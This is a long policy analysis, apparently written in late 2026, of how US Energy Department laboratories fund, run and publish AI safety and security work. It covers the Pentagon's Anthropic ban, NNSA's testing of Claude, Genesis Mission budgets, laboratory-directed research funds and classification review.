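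A second case, about the Pentagon alone, had the opposite result. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) attributes the difference largely to the wording of two statutes. The California case concerned a law on sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this does not require a bad motive. The courts also disagreed about the facts, since the Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's speech.

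MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products and that the California ruling remains in place. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) confirms that the Washington ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The Energy Department and its laboratories may therefore use Claude, or stop using it for an ordinary lawful reason. Further appeals could change this.

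The Pentagon's ban may still affect the laboratories indirectly, because they do a lot of work for the armed forces. Contractors cannot use Anthropic's products on Pentagon contracts, though according to the National Law Review it is unclear whether this covers tools shared by a contractor's whole staff. The Pentagon usually pays for laboratory work through agreements with the Energy Department, so the ban may not apply in the same way. A cautious laboratory might still avoid using Claude on its defense projects.

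In June, an unrelated dispute cut off access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, and in response Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions on some of its most powerful* reported that the interruption lasted more than two weeks. Laboratories employ many foreign scientists, so such a rule could disrupt their research even when the department has no dispute with the developer.

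### Whether the testing stopped

No public document confirms that NNSA stopped testing Claude for nuclear risk, but it probably paused the tests, because its instruction applied to any work it funded that used Anthropic's models, including a red team questioning Claude. NNSA confirmed to Salem in March that the department was reviewing Anthropic's technology, and it mentioned no exception for safety tests.

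The stop-work orders are further evidence that Anthropic was probably doing something for NNSA besides selling access. Such an order tells a contractor to halt work under a contract, whereas a customer can end a subscription by cancelling it. The work may have been the tests, more safeguards or an unrelated software project.

NNSA's testing probably paused in March, and outsiders cannot tell whether it restarted. The injunction removed the legal basis for a pause, and the government's certification suggests that NNSA withdrew its orders by early April. NNSA could then have resumed testing but did not have to, and since June no published presidential directive has required it to test frontier models. Anthropic's September system card has no nuclear section, but that does not show whether testing had resumed.

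Anthropic runs the nuclear content classifier, so a pause would not have switched it off. But a pause would have interrupted any work on updating NNSA's list of warning signs or checking new models against that list. Other parts of the government examined Anthropic's models after the break. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his team had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

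The president's order did not distinguish between using a model and testing it, although distrust of a supplier is a reason to stop using its model but keep testing it. Millions of people kept using Claude after the agencies stopped, and any help it could give a weapons program was as dangerous as before. Officials could exempt safety evaluations from future orders of this kind.

The Washington ruling may also discourage safeguards. Under the majority's interpretation, training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, even if the developer's intentions are good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that this interpretation could allow the government to exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes. A developer that wants Pentagon contracts now has a reason to build fewer restrictions into the models it supplies, including some that a safety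 tester might recommend.

### Judging a supplier

A laboratory that depends on a company's model may be reluctant to find fault with it. Livermore has given Claude to its whole staff, which includes some of the few people qualified to grade a model's answers on weapon design. Managers whose projects run on donated computing also have a reason not to embarrass the donor, and the Genesis Mission relies heavily on company donations. Companies have pledged $2.5 billion, more than five times the roughly $468 million that Senate appropriators recently proposed as a ceiling for the department's Genesis work, although the pledges may cover several years.

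There is no published case of a laboratory softening a finding for this reason, but that is only slightly reassuring because the findings most open to such pressure are secret. Having several suppliers reduces the danger somewhat, since a laboratory that can switch from Claude to a Google or OpenAI model has less to lose by criticizing Anthropic. Competition does not help, however, if all the suppliers would prefer lenient tests.

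Testers can sometimes work without the developer, as GAO did in its covert test of public chatbots. But for nuclear tests, the developer has to supply the model on a classified system and fix any problems the tests find. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* acknowledges that the developer needs the testers too.

The reply is a reason to cooperate on the test, but not to rely on the developer's money or products. The department could put testing in a separate contract, pay for it from public funds and assign it to staff whose other projects do not depend on the developer. The contract could also guarantee that testing continues if the laboratory stops buying the product. The developer could still refuse to take part unless a law like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill required it to.

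The events of 2026 showed that pressure can also come from the government. The president, whose government employs NNSA's testers and funds the laboratories, had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". A favorable report on Claude might then have looked disloyal, and a harsh one like part of the punishment. Agreeing on the scoring rules before a test and letting cleared reviewers from another agency see the results would protect testers from both kinds of pressure.

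## Who pays for the safety work

The laboratories have little money of their own, so almost every safety project needs a sponsor. The money comes from Congress's appropriations for the Office of Science and NNSA, from other federal agencies, and from companies. The sponsor usually decides what the project studies and often influences who may read the results.

### From an appropriation to a project

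Congress normally funds the Energy Department through a yearly Energy and Water Development appropriations act. The act for fiscal year 2026 gave the Office of Science $8.25 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The office divides this among its programs, including Advanced Scientific Computing Research, which received $1.12 billion to run supercomputers and fund research in mathematics and computer science. A program manager can fund a laboratory team directly or invite proposals and have outside scientists review them. The department then adds the money to the laboratory's operating contract, and the contractor pays the researchers.

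Scientists funded this way choose their own methods and can usually publish, but their work has to serve the program's science. A program on AI for science supported SelfGrader, the jailbreak detector that an Oak Ridge researcher helped develop. Research on whether a chatbot would deceive its operators is harder to fit into such a program because it doesn't belong to chemistry, fusion or any of the office's other fields.

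NNSA has two accounts that matter for AI safety. Weapons Activities, with $20.4 billion in 2026, pays for the weapons codes and the computers that run them, so it also pays for checking any AI used in place of those codes. Its managers want to know whether weapons designers can rely on the AI's answers. Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation, which is about a tenth of that size, funds NNSA's counterterrorism work, so it probably paid for the red teaming of Claude. The main concern for its managers is whether an AI's answers would help an enemy. Classification rules limit who may see the results of work funded by either account.

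The two accounts may soon move in opposite directions. The House bill for fiscal 2027 would raise Weapons Activities by 8%, to $22.1 billion, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). House Appropriations Committee Democrats calculate that the bill would cut nonproliferation by 12%. NNSA would then have more money for using and assuring AI in weapons work, but less in the account that probably pays for testing commercial models. The Senate's draft would give NNSA more than the House bill, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*, so the final amount may be higher.

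Other agencies pay the laboratories out of their own appropriations. The Air Force, for example, can sign an agreement with the Energy Department and have a laboratory do the work as a Strategic Partnership Project. These projects usually address a narrow, practical question, such as whether an enemy could fool the software in a particular aircraft. The paying agency receives the report and can restrict its distribution.

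An agency that pays for safety work has a system to protect and a reason to act on the findings. But it will rarely pay to study dangers that no particular agency is responsible for. This may help explain why Oak Ridge's AI security center does so little work on loss of control. Oak Ridge has not published what the center's Air Force and Homeland Security partners pay, and the payments would appear in those agencies' budgets, within much larger research programs.

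Companies mostly contribute computing, tokens and access to models. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil called the gap between the computing that scientists could use and what the laboratories have "massive", and said the department is looking to the private sector to help fill it. A laboratory that accepts a company's tokens for safety tests still needs public money to pay the people who run the tests and the weapons designers or biologists who grade the model's answers.

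### What the Genesis figures measure

The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission committed no money to it. Officials have since announced large sums, but these are different kinds of funding and some overlap, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Sum | What it is | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $150 million and $115 million | AI money for the department and for NNSA in the July 2025 reconciliation law | Enacted |
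| $320 million | First investments, announced in December 2025 | Awarded |
| $293 million | Money offered in March 2026 for work on the science challenges | Offered to applicants; first awards made in July |
| $159 million | Phase II project awards, announced in October 2026 | Awarded |
| More than $5 billion | Commitments by about 15 federal agencies | Announced |
| $2.5 billion | Company commitments, including computing, model access and tokens | Pledged |
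| $1.2 billion | White House request for an AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027 | Rejected by both chambers |
| About $467.8 million | Ceiling on Genesis-related work in the Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 | Not law |

Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, a package of tax and spending measures, more than four months before the executive order. The $150 million appears in section 50404 of the law (Hill Heat, *Review of the Department of Energy Re-organization*, 2025). *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the money was for work toward "self-improving AI models" for science and engineering, mainly cleaning and preparing scientific data. This purpose probably explains why the Genesis models consortium has a team named "AI Self Improvement". Neither source's description of the $150 million mentions testing such models.

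NNSA's $115 million was for speeding up its missions with AI. The law gave NNSA $3.885 billion in all, to spend by the end of fiscal 2029. If the AI money is part of that total, it is about 3% of it.

Some of the $320 million in first investments came from the reconciliation law. Zhang reports that $30 million went to Argonne for the models consortium, which includes the safety team, and $40 million to four laboratories for the American Science Cloud. Other awards funded work that combines computing with particle physics, nuclear science and basic energy research. The department had opened the competition for some of these in 2024, before the mission existed, so not all of the $320 million was new spending.

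The department offered the $293 million in its competition, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. The $159 million figure comes from Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, who also lists $96 million for early-career researchers. Some or all of the $159 million may be part of the $293 million. If the $159 million went to the 12 larger October awards, they average about $13 million each, roughly 18 times the biggest Phase I grant.

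*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) mentions the $5 billion together with the 278 projects that the department chose in July, which could wrongly suggest that the money pays only for them. That would be $18 million per project, but most of the awards were worth $750,000 or less. Part of the $5 billion may not be cash, because the White House also lists datasets and research facilities among the agencies' contributions. The total also does not show how much of the money is new and how much the agencies would have spent on similar research anyway.

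### The 2027 budget after the stopgap

The department created its Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in November 2025 to oversee the Genesis Mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Congress that the $1.2 billion request would support AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge (Wright (2026)), so the rejection of that request was mainly a setback for hardware. It could still slow safety research, because large automated tests compete with fusion and chemistry research for supercomputer time.

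The House Appropriations Committee rejected the new office but supported the Genesis mission. It funded only two of the six new offices or accounts that the administration had proposed, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *House Appropriations Committee Passes FY2027 Dept of Energy Funding Bill*. But it also proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, with more support for AI, including Genesis, according to its own summary. The American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026) reports that the committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs.

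The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published its draft on November 12. FedScoop reports that the draft would cap spending on Genesis-related work at about $467.8 million across three of the department's offices. The cap is about 39% of what the White House wanted for the new office, though the two figures are not directly comparable, because the request was for one office and mostly for machines. The department could spend less than the cap, and it could spend none of the money on safety.

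The department began fiscal 2027 on October 1 without a new appropriations act. A stopgap law keeps the department and its laboratories at 2026 funding levels until midnight on December 11. In late November the House and Senate had not agreed on a full-year bill, and they would have less than two weeks to do so after returning from recess. Representative Chuck Fleischmann, who manages the House bill, said in October that he expected it to pass in time. But the White House has sent Congress a list of exceptions it wants in the next stopgap law, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*, so officials were preparing for a possible further delay.

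Stopgap funding laws generally prevent agencies from starting new programs. An existing red team can continue at last year's funding level, but a new program for testing frontier models would normally have to wait for a full-year appropriations act or an exception. Developers replace their models so often that even a short budget delay can leave a whole generation untested.

### Looking for a safety line

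The House Science Committee's office-by-office overview of the 2027 budget request names only one program that clearly concerns the safety or security of AI. That program, AI-FORTS, deals with AI in energy systems, and the overview gives no dollar figure for it. AI-FORTS belongs to the department's energy security office, which received $190 million in 2026. The administration proposed cutting that office's budget by 16%, to $160 million, while listing support for AI-FORTS among its priorities. The House bill would keep the office at $190 million.

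The overview also describes the five parts of the computing research program and the purposes of the proposed AI and quantum office, but neither description mentions AI assurance, model evaluation or red teaming. The department's full budget justifications are much more detailed, with separate volumes for different offices, so they could well include a small safety item that the 17-page overview leaves out.

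| Work | Kind | Sum in the overview or in public announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Nine Genesis projects | Mostly AI security | No total; $4.5 million to $6.75 million if each received a standard Phase I award |
| Safety team in the Genesis models consortium | Unclear | None; the whole consortium received $30 million |
| NNSA tests of commercial models | Red teaming | None |
| Checks on AI used in weapons work | AI assurance | None |
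| AI-FORTS | AI security | None |
| Oak Ridge's AI security center | AI security | None |

Even at the top of the range, the nine projects would account for 2.3% of the $293 million the department offered. This estimate leaves out safety work within other projects.

The tests of commercial models may be missing from budget summaries because they are cheap. Suppose NNSA's red team had ten full-time experts who each cost $500,000 a year, including overhead. The total of $5 million would be about 0.24% of the $2.08 billion that the House proposed for nonproliferation. A committee would be unlikely to mention such a small item in a summary. A determined administrator could find the money without asking Congress, but an administrator could just as easily stop paying for the tests, and outsiders might never notice.

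A separate budget line for testing and assurance would make such a cut visible. Congress could, for example, set aside 3% of the Senate's proposed Genesis ceiling, or about $14 million a year. That would be at least twice the estimated total for the nine projects, and the department would have to account for how it spent the money.

The argument against a separate budget line is that opponents can cut it more easily. Both chambers refused all $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office but left most AI research within the Office of Science alone. Safety work inside a large, popular account such as Weapons Activities may survive better and grow with the account. This is a reasonable defense of the present arrangement for AI assurance, because weapons managers need reliable answers and have their own reasons to pay for them. It is less convincing for tests of commercial models, which would gain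 more from a separate line because they protect the public but do little to help NNSA's other programs meet their goals.

### Whether Genesis takes money from other research

Critics say that Gil's office is diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission. Gil "pushed back" on those reports in an interview, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). In another interview that month, he told FedScoop that funding limited the mission and that he was asking Congress for more investment.

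The Genesis Mission uses money from the department's regular budget. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, by the Washington think tank IFP, reports that most of the funding comes from annual appropriations, including for efforts the Office of Science already supported, or from the laboratories' own discretionary research funds. Gil similarly told Congress in December 2025 that the mission drew on both new authorizations and existing program investments (Department of Energy, 2025).

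This does not prove that his office diverted funds. If a laboratory was already building an AI model of a fusion reactor and the department now calls it a Genesis project, no other scientist has lost funding. But the critics are right if a program manager ends a study of soil microbes to pay for that model. An outsider would need to know what each program spent on research without AI before and after the mission began to tell these cases apart.

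Congress gave the Office of Science $8.24 billion in 2025. Congressional documents put its 2026 budget at either $8.25 billion or $8.4 billion, and the $150 million difference equals the AI money in the reconciliation law. If the larger figure includes that money, as seems likely, the rest of the office's budget rose by only $10 million, or about 0.1%, which is a cut after inflation. Any Genesis project that relied on the regular budget would then have left less for other research, even if nobody canceled a grant to pay for it.

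The 2027 request looked more like a diversion of money from science to AI. It would have cut the Office of Science by $1.11 billion and given the new AI office $1.2 billion. The House Science Committee describes the $1.2 billion as money reallocated from the Office of Science, but the Congressional Research Service reports that it would have come from unspent funds under the 2021 infrastructure law. If so, the administration wanted less for the sciences and more for AI, but without a direct transfer between them. Biological and environmental research would have lost 54% of its funding, although the House bill restores most of that. A cut that deep could have hurt AI safety, because the department needs biologists who can judge whether a model's advice on pathogens is dangerous.

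Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official, told Liu that the competition was worthwhile but that he worried about the proposed 55% cut to the National Science Foundation, another large funder of research. Gil's office does not control that agency's budget, so Ramzanali was criticizing the president's priorities rather than the Genesis Mission's budget.

Scientists respond to such changes by rewriting their plans. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, was trying to renew a federal grant when he learned in January that the program was ending. He told Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, that he saw the Genesis Mission as a chance to write a focused proposal on AI that designs genomes, which his laboratory was already developing. The department funded it. Isaacs was fortunate that his research suited the new program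 better than testing such models for danger would have.

### How foundation money compares

Private foundations pay for much of the AI safety research done outside companies. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over the next five months, about six times the upper estimate for the nine Genesis projects. Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects the same month, or about $370,000 each. A Phase I Genesis award is somewhat larger but must be spent within nine months.

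A foundation can fund research on a subject such as deception by AI systems without having to show that the work speeds up fusion research or protects an aircraft, and it usually wants its grantees to publish. But its money depends on a few donors, who can lose interest, and it can't buy access to Restricted Data. A laboratory would normally have to charge a foundation the full cost of the work, which makes laboratory scientists expensive compared with a university's graduate students.

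Total federal research funding is steadier than the funding of any one scientist. The Office of Science's regular budget barely changed between 2025 and 2026, while the administration terminated or froze thousands of research grants across the government. A laboratory red team that needs years to build expertise could also lose its funding if it depends on short awards. Foundations are not a realistic alternative to federal funding when the work is testing AI models for nuclear risks.

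## Laboratory-directed research funds as seed money

A laboratory can study AI safety without a sponsor by paying from its Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) fund, which it raises by adding a small charge to its other work. In fiscal year 2025, the 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion in LDRD funds on 2,648 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). One percent of that would be more than the upper estimate for all nine Genesis safety projects.

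Before the Energy Department existed, the Atomic Energy Commission let the laboratories pursue some of their own ideas so that they could respond quickly to new developments and keep their best scientists. The department made this a formal program in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

### From a charge to a project

Each laboratory charges the same percentage rate on nearly all its work, including work for other agencies and companies. The main exemptions are large construction projects and LDRD itself. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), an order approved in August, requires a uniform rate, so a laboratory cannot charge a favored program less.

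The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* caps the LDRD rate at 6% for the contractor-run laboratories. A separate section, in *Title 10*, requires that the three weapons laboratories receive between 5% and 7% of their national security money from the department for LDRD. Only the weapons laboratories have a guaranteed minimum, and they spend about two-thirds of all LDRD money.

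| Laboratory, fiscal 2025 | Cost of work charged | LDRD | Rate | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | $4,843 million | $265 million | 5.48% | 536 | $495,000 |
| Los Alamos | $4,101 million | $227 million | 5.54% | 443 | $513,000 |
| Livermore | $2,986 million | $177 million | 5.92% | 247 | $716,000 |
| Oak Ridge | $2,127 million | $65 million | 3.07% | 217 | $301,000 |
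| Argonne | $1,206 million | $34 million | 2.84% | 191 | $179,000 |
| All 17 | $23,687 million | $1,007 million | 4.25% | 2,648 | $380,000 |

Staff propose the projects, and other scientists or technical managers at the laboratory review them. Under the August order, a significant number should come from individual researchers or small teams. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory received 170 submissions for fiscal 2026 and was funding 113 projects, for $25.7 million in total, when it published Berkeley Lab's *LDRD Program Announces FY26 Projects* (2025). If all 113 were among those submissions, about two-thirds of the submissions were funded.

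Until this August, the department also had to agree to each project before work began. Under the new order, a federal site office instead approves the laboratory's LDRD program as a whole, and the laboratory submits a new plan at least every five years. This should let projects start sooner, but the change takes effect at each laboratory through its operating contract, so some laboratories may follow the old procedure for a while.

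Projects are normally small and last no more than 36 months. At Jefferson Lab, teams must spend their money within the fiscal year and compete again each year to continue, according to the lab's *Laboratory Directed Research & Development*.

### What Oak Ridge's fund could buy

Oak Ridge had a budget of $2.193 billion for operations and equipment in 2025, including $65.5 million for LDRD. A charge of about 3.1% on the other $2.127 billion funded LDRD. Oak Ridge's *FY 2025 Completed Projects Report* (2026) gives the rate as 3.0% because it divides by the whole budget. At the legal ceiling of 6%, the fund would be about $128 million, nearly double the 2025 amount.

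A $1 million Air Force study would carry an extra charge of about $31,000. Outside customers accounted for roughly 17% of Oak Ridge's work, so they contributed around $11 million to the fund.

The laboratory's 217 active projects received an average of about $302,000 each from the fund for the year, but averages varied widely among its several competitions. The 105 projects in the Director's R&D Program, which serves the laboratory's strategic priorities, averaged $449,000. The 52 in the Seed Program, which supports risky, early-stage ideas, averaged $135,000. A full year of work probably costs somewhat more than these averages, since some projects started or finished partway through the year.

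An AI safety project that received the Director's average for three years would cost $1.35 million in all and take about 0.7% of the fund each year. The laboratory would need $14.6 million of other work to raise one year of that funding. If an expert costs $500,000 a year, the figure assumed earlier for NNSA's red team, one year's funding would not quite cover one full-time. A standing red team of ten would take about 7.6% of the fund. LDRD money therefore suits a few people testing an idea part-time, but it is a poor way to pay for tests that must run for years.

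### AI projects that ended in 2025

Oak Ridge's report describes about 95 LDRD projects that ended in fiscal 2025. Six belonged to the laboratory's AI Initiative, one of the priorities within the Director's program. Only one of the six was about attacks on AI models, though several of the titles suggest safety work. The summaries do not give costs.

| Project | What the team did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
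| Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale | Results restricted | AI security, going by the title |
| Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications | Explained and measured the uncertainty of water forecasts; built a weather model | Part assurance, part capability |
| Automating Cyber Defense Using Reinforcement Learning | Trained agents to defend computer networks | AI used for security |
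| Next-Generation Security for Interconnected Systems | Detected attacks on vehicles and control systems | AI used for security |
| Design of Resilient Internet of Things/Edge with Federated Tiny Machine Learning | Put small attack detectors on cheap devices | AI used for security |
| Credible, Trustworthy, Automated Materials Discovery Beyond Inorganics | Combined models that propose and simulate new materials | Capability |

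The vulnerability project's team included Edmon Begoli and Amir Sadovnik of CAISER, Oak Ridge's AI security center. The laboratory has marked the results as Controlled Unclassified Information, a label for material that is not secret but can't be freely distributed, so outsiders can't tell what the team found. The project's title nearly describes Photon, the attack-finding software that Oak Ridge introduced in March 2026. The project may well have led to Photon, but the entry does not mention it.

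Part of the assurance project's work fit its title. The team estimated the uncertainty in forecasts of how much water would reach a reservoir up to 30 days ahead, and identified the weather and water conditions that influenced the forecasts most. A dam operator could use both to decide when to distrust a forecast. The project's flood model classified river floods correctly 92% of the time and storm surges 93%, but a slower type of surge only 80%. Much of the remaining work was on capability. The team built a foundation model for weather and land that made some simulations up to ten times faster, and ran it across 65,536 graphics processors on Frontier.

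The three security projects used AI to protect other systems. In the first, agents learned to place decoys in networks they had not seen before, and an attacker targeted a decoy instead of the real server. The agents also worked when the team moved them from a simulation to a more realistic copy of a network. A power company would still want to know how an attacker might fool such an agent, which is a separate research problem.

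For example, the team working on cheap devices shrank its detectors by storing their numbers less precisely, and found that this saved memory without making the detectors worse at classifying network traffic. But the tests did not measure whether the smaller models were easier to fool. Austria, Begoli and Sadovnik studied that question in their paper on model size.

LDRD has also funded public AI security work, including Lantern, Oak Ridge's tool for trying attacks on image models, and part of the Los Alamos research on detecting manipulated inputs.

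### How CAISER grew out of the fund

Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes its AI Initiative as an "internal research investment" and CAISER as an expansion of that initiative. The initiative gets its money through the Director's program, so CAISER grew out of work that LDRD had paid for. LDRD did not necessarily pay for the center itself, which had federal partners from the start.

The AI Initiative's stated purpose changed after CAISER opened in 2023. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Program FY 2023 Completed Projects Report* (2024), the initiative concentrated that year on fast substitutes for simulations, the design and optimization of complex systems, and models that predict how such systems perform. Robustness was one consideration among several. A separate LDRD initiative on cybersecurity included attacks on AI as one of its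 four topics, because fooling an AI-based defense is an effective way to get past it. By 2025, the AI Initiative's stated focus was "secure, trustworthy, and energy-efficient AI".

The new wording implies more safety work than the initiative's program contains. The initiative has three application areas: scientific discovery, automated experiments and national security, where AI is used to detect threats and make plans. Prasanna Balaprakash, who directs Oak Ridge's AI programs, argues in ORNL Review's *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025) that the laboratory's AI efforts in science and national security "enhance each other". That is plausible, since a good method for estimating errors is useful in both, but the overlap also makes it easy to count a weather model as trustworthy AI.

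Oak Ridge has run an LDRD initiative that covers AI security and, to some extent, AI assurance. None of the lab's 12 LDRD initiatives for 2025 was about AI systems that deceive their operators or escape their control.

### Freedom, within limits

The rules would allow such research. A project must be at the forefront of science or technology and relevant to the missions of the department or NNSA. The laboratories are starting to let AI agents choose and run experiments, so a scientist could easily argue that an agent's honesty matters to the mission.

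Laboratories can also use LDRD money for their part in a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), so a laboratory could evaluate a model with its developer without waiting for a new appropriation. The project could probably start even while a stopgap budget law delays new federal programs, because the charge on existing work that funds LDRD would still bring in money.

The funds also help laboratories recruit. In 2025 Oak Ridge spent about $11.3 million, a sixth of its fund, on competitions for new hires, fellows and early-career scientists. Berkeley's early-career awards last two to three years. AI companies can pay more than a laboratory, so the chance to choose a research subject may be one of the better things a laboratory can offer.

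In practice, managers decide how much of this freedom the staff get. About 72% of Oak Ridge's fund went to the Director's program, and the laboratory aligned that program's initiatives with its strategic plan and with "emerging sponsor needs". A team can start work without a sponsor, but it has a better chance of being funded if managers expect one to appear.

An LDRD project will normally need a sponsor after three years at most. The department's order forbids using LDRD money to top up work that a sponsor already funds. With a few exceptions, it also forbids starting a project that needs other money to reach its technical goals. *2025 LDRD Annual Report* (Sullivan, 2026) describes Argonne's projects as a way to develop ideas far enough to seek further support. Sponsors are easier to find for AI security than for loss of control, so a team studying loss of control could produce excellent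 results and still have to break up when its LDRD money ended.

The weapons laboratories may have less freedom to choose AI projects than their large LDRD funds suggest. Since fiscal 2026, the U.S. Code's *Appropriate Scoping of Artificial Intelligence Research Within the Administration* has restricted NNSA's money for AI research to supporting its nuclear security missions. The provision does not mention LDRD, and the laboratories raise some of their LDRD money from other customers, so its effect on the funds is uncertain. Research on an AI model's errors in weapons work would clearly qualify, but a cautious manager might turn down a project on whether chatbots give dangerous advice about pathogens. The law still lets the laboratories help with wider national security AI programs if an organization outside the Energy Department pays the full cost.

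### Whether the charge is fair

The charge works much like a tax on sponsors. An agency that orders a drone study also helps pay for research it did not ask for and might not have chosen, such as work on cancer drugs or fusion reactors.

Congress has responded by keeping the fund but controlling it. Appropriations acts between 2006 and 2010 allowed a charge of up to 8%, and in 2014 Congress cut the limit to 6%. It asked the department to tell other agencies that part of their payments would go to LDRD. It also required any LDRD work that uses Homeland Security money to support Homeland Security's missions. AI security research for CAISER's partner should easily meet this condition. Congress became more generous to the weapons laboratories, however. A law for fiscal 2016 created the 5% minimum, and later laws stopped these laboratories from spending LDRD money on general overhead, so that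 more of it reaches the research.

The department replies that customers get their money's worth. Each laboratory sorted its 2025 projects by their relevance to defense, non-defense and homeland security work. In every category, the relevant projects were worth at least as much as those customers had paid in. The test is lenient because one project can count in all three categories. Research on fooling image recognition, for example, could serve an Air Force drone, an automated microscope and an airport gate.

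Douglas Kothe, chief research officer at Sandia National Laboratories, calls the fund "one of the most consequential investments we make on behalf of our country" in the laboratory's *FY25 LDRD Annual Report* (2026). Oak Ridge says the fund is a small part of its research budget but essential to its ability to respond to national needs. Both laboratories depend on the money, so their praise is not strong evidence of the fund's value. CAISER is better evidence, because two agencies wanted to work with a center that had grown out of research their own programs had not commissioned.

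One success does not show how the fund performs overall. The August order requires the Office of Science to develop consistent performance measures across the laboratories. If these included the share of projects that later found a sponsor, and the cost of those that did not, Congress could judge the charge on more than selected examples.

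## Classification review and the path to publication

Authors need the laboratory's approval before they publish a project's results, regardless of who funds it. Most AI safety papers probably pass review easily. Papers that touch on nuclear weapons are harder to review because language models combine facts and produce new ones, while the rules are mostly written for documents with fixed contents.

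Suppose a scientist at Los Alamos has measured how often a public language model gives confident but wrong answers about plutonium. The draft paper contains 400 questions, the model's answers and a grade for each one.

### From a draft to a release number

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the Department of Energy authority over Restricted Data throughout the government, according to the department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). The detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

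The author first has to work out whether the paper falls within a classified subject area, which is any subject that has classification guidance. The Department of Energy (2022) counted 128 classification guides. A document in such an area needs a review even if everything in it is unclassified, according to UCOR's *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*. UCOR is a cleanup contractor at Oak Ridge that follows the department's order on identifying classified information. A paper on fooling image classifiers might fall outside every classified subject area, unlike a paper on plutonium.

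Until the review is done, the author has to protect the draft as if it held the most sensitive information it might contain. The author therefore cannot email it to a university colleague or ask a public chatbot to improve the English. The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) also prohibits agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into internet-connected AI systems.

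A derivative classifier then compares the draft with the guides. The classifier must base the decision on a guide, an official bulletin or an already marked classified document, and may not classify a fact just because it seems dangerous. The rules presume that most of plutonium's physical and chemical properties at standard temperature and pressure are unclassified. They also presume that a material's properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if the information is useful mainly for weapons work. A question about plutonium's density at room temperature would therefore pass review, but one about its behavior at extreme pressure might not.

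The derivative classifier's decision is enough for a document that stays inside the system. If the author wants to publish a document that may contain Restricted Data, the department's Director of Classification or an official with delegated authority must also review it. Besides journal articles, public release includes websites, information for Congress and briefings with members of the public in the audience, according to UCOR's *Be sure public release items receive appropriate reviews*. An author therefore can't present results at a conference before getting approval.

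Passing the classification review does not settle whether the laboratory can release the paper, because several other restrictions apply to unclassified work.

| Review | What it looks for | Possible problem in an AI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled unclassified information | Material that a law or government-wide policy restricts | An unrepaired weakness in an agency's AI system |
| Unclassified controlled nuclear information | Sensitive details about nuclear facilities and their security | Camera positions in a study of AI surveillance |
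| Export control | Technology that foreigners may receive only with permission | Code that helps to design an enrichment plant |
| Patents | Inventions the laboratory may want to protect first | A new way of detecting attacks on a model |
| Restricted research topics | Subjects on the department's own list of risky technologies | A method that falls under a listed technology |

The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order approved in August, changed the rules for the first two reviews. It canceled the department's separate orders on both kinds of information and refers laboratories to federal regulations instead. Officials who review controlled nuclear information must pass a practical examination and be retested every three years to keep their authority.

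The main nuclear export rule, Part 810 of the department's regulations, controls technical help to foreign nuclear programs. It exempts public information and the results of fundamental research, and these exemptions should cover most papers on a language model's mistakes. The laboratory still has to check papers before publication, because nobody can withdraw information from foreign readers afterwards.

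The patent review must also come before publication, because in many countries an inventor who publishes first loses the right to a patent. For some nuclear inventions, officials decide under the Department of Energy's *Identifying Classified Information* (2014) whether to impose a secrecy order on the patent application or to control the invention as Restricted Data.

Before publishing research on a restricted topic, a laboratory must notify the office that funded the work and the office that oversees the laboratory. This rule, in the Department of Energy's order *Scientific and Technical Information Management* (2026), requires notice but does not mention approval. An office that disliked a paper would still have time to object.

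After the reviews, the laboratory gives the paper a release number. At Los Alamos the number begins with LA-UR, where UR stands for "unlimited release". The author can then post the paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers, or send it to a journal. If a referee asks for more questions and answers, the additions may need their own review.

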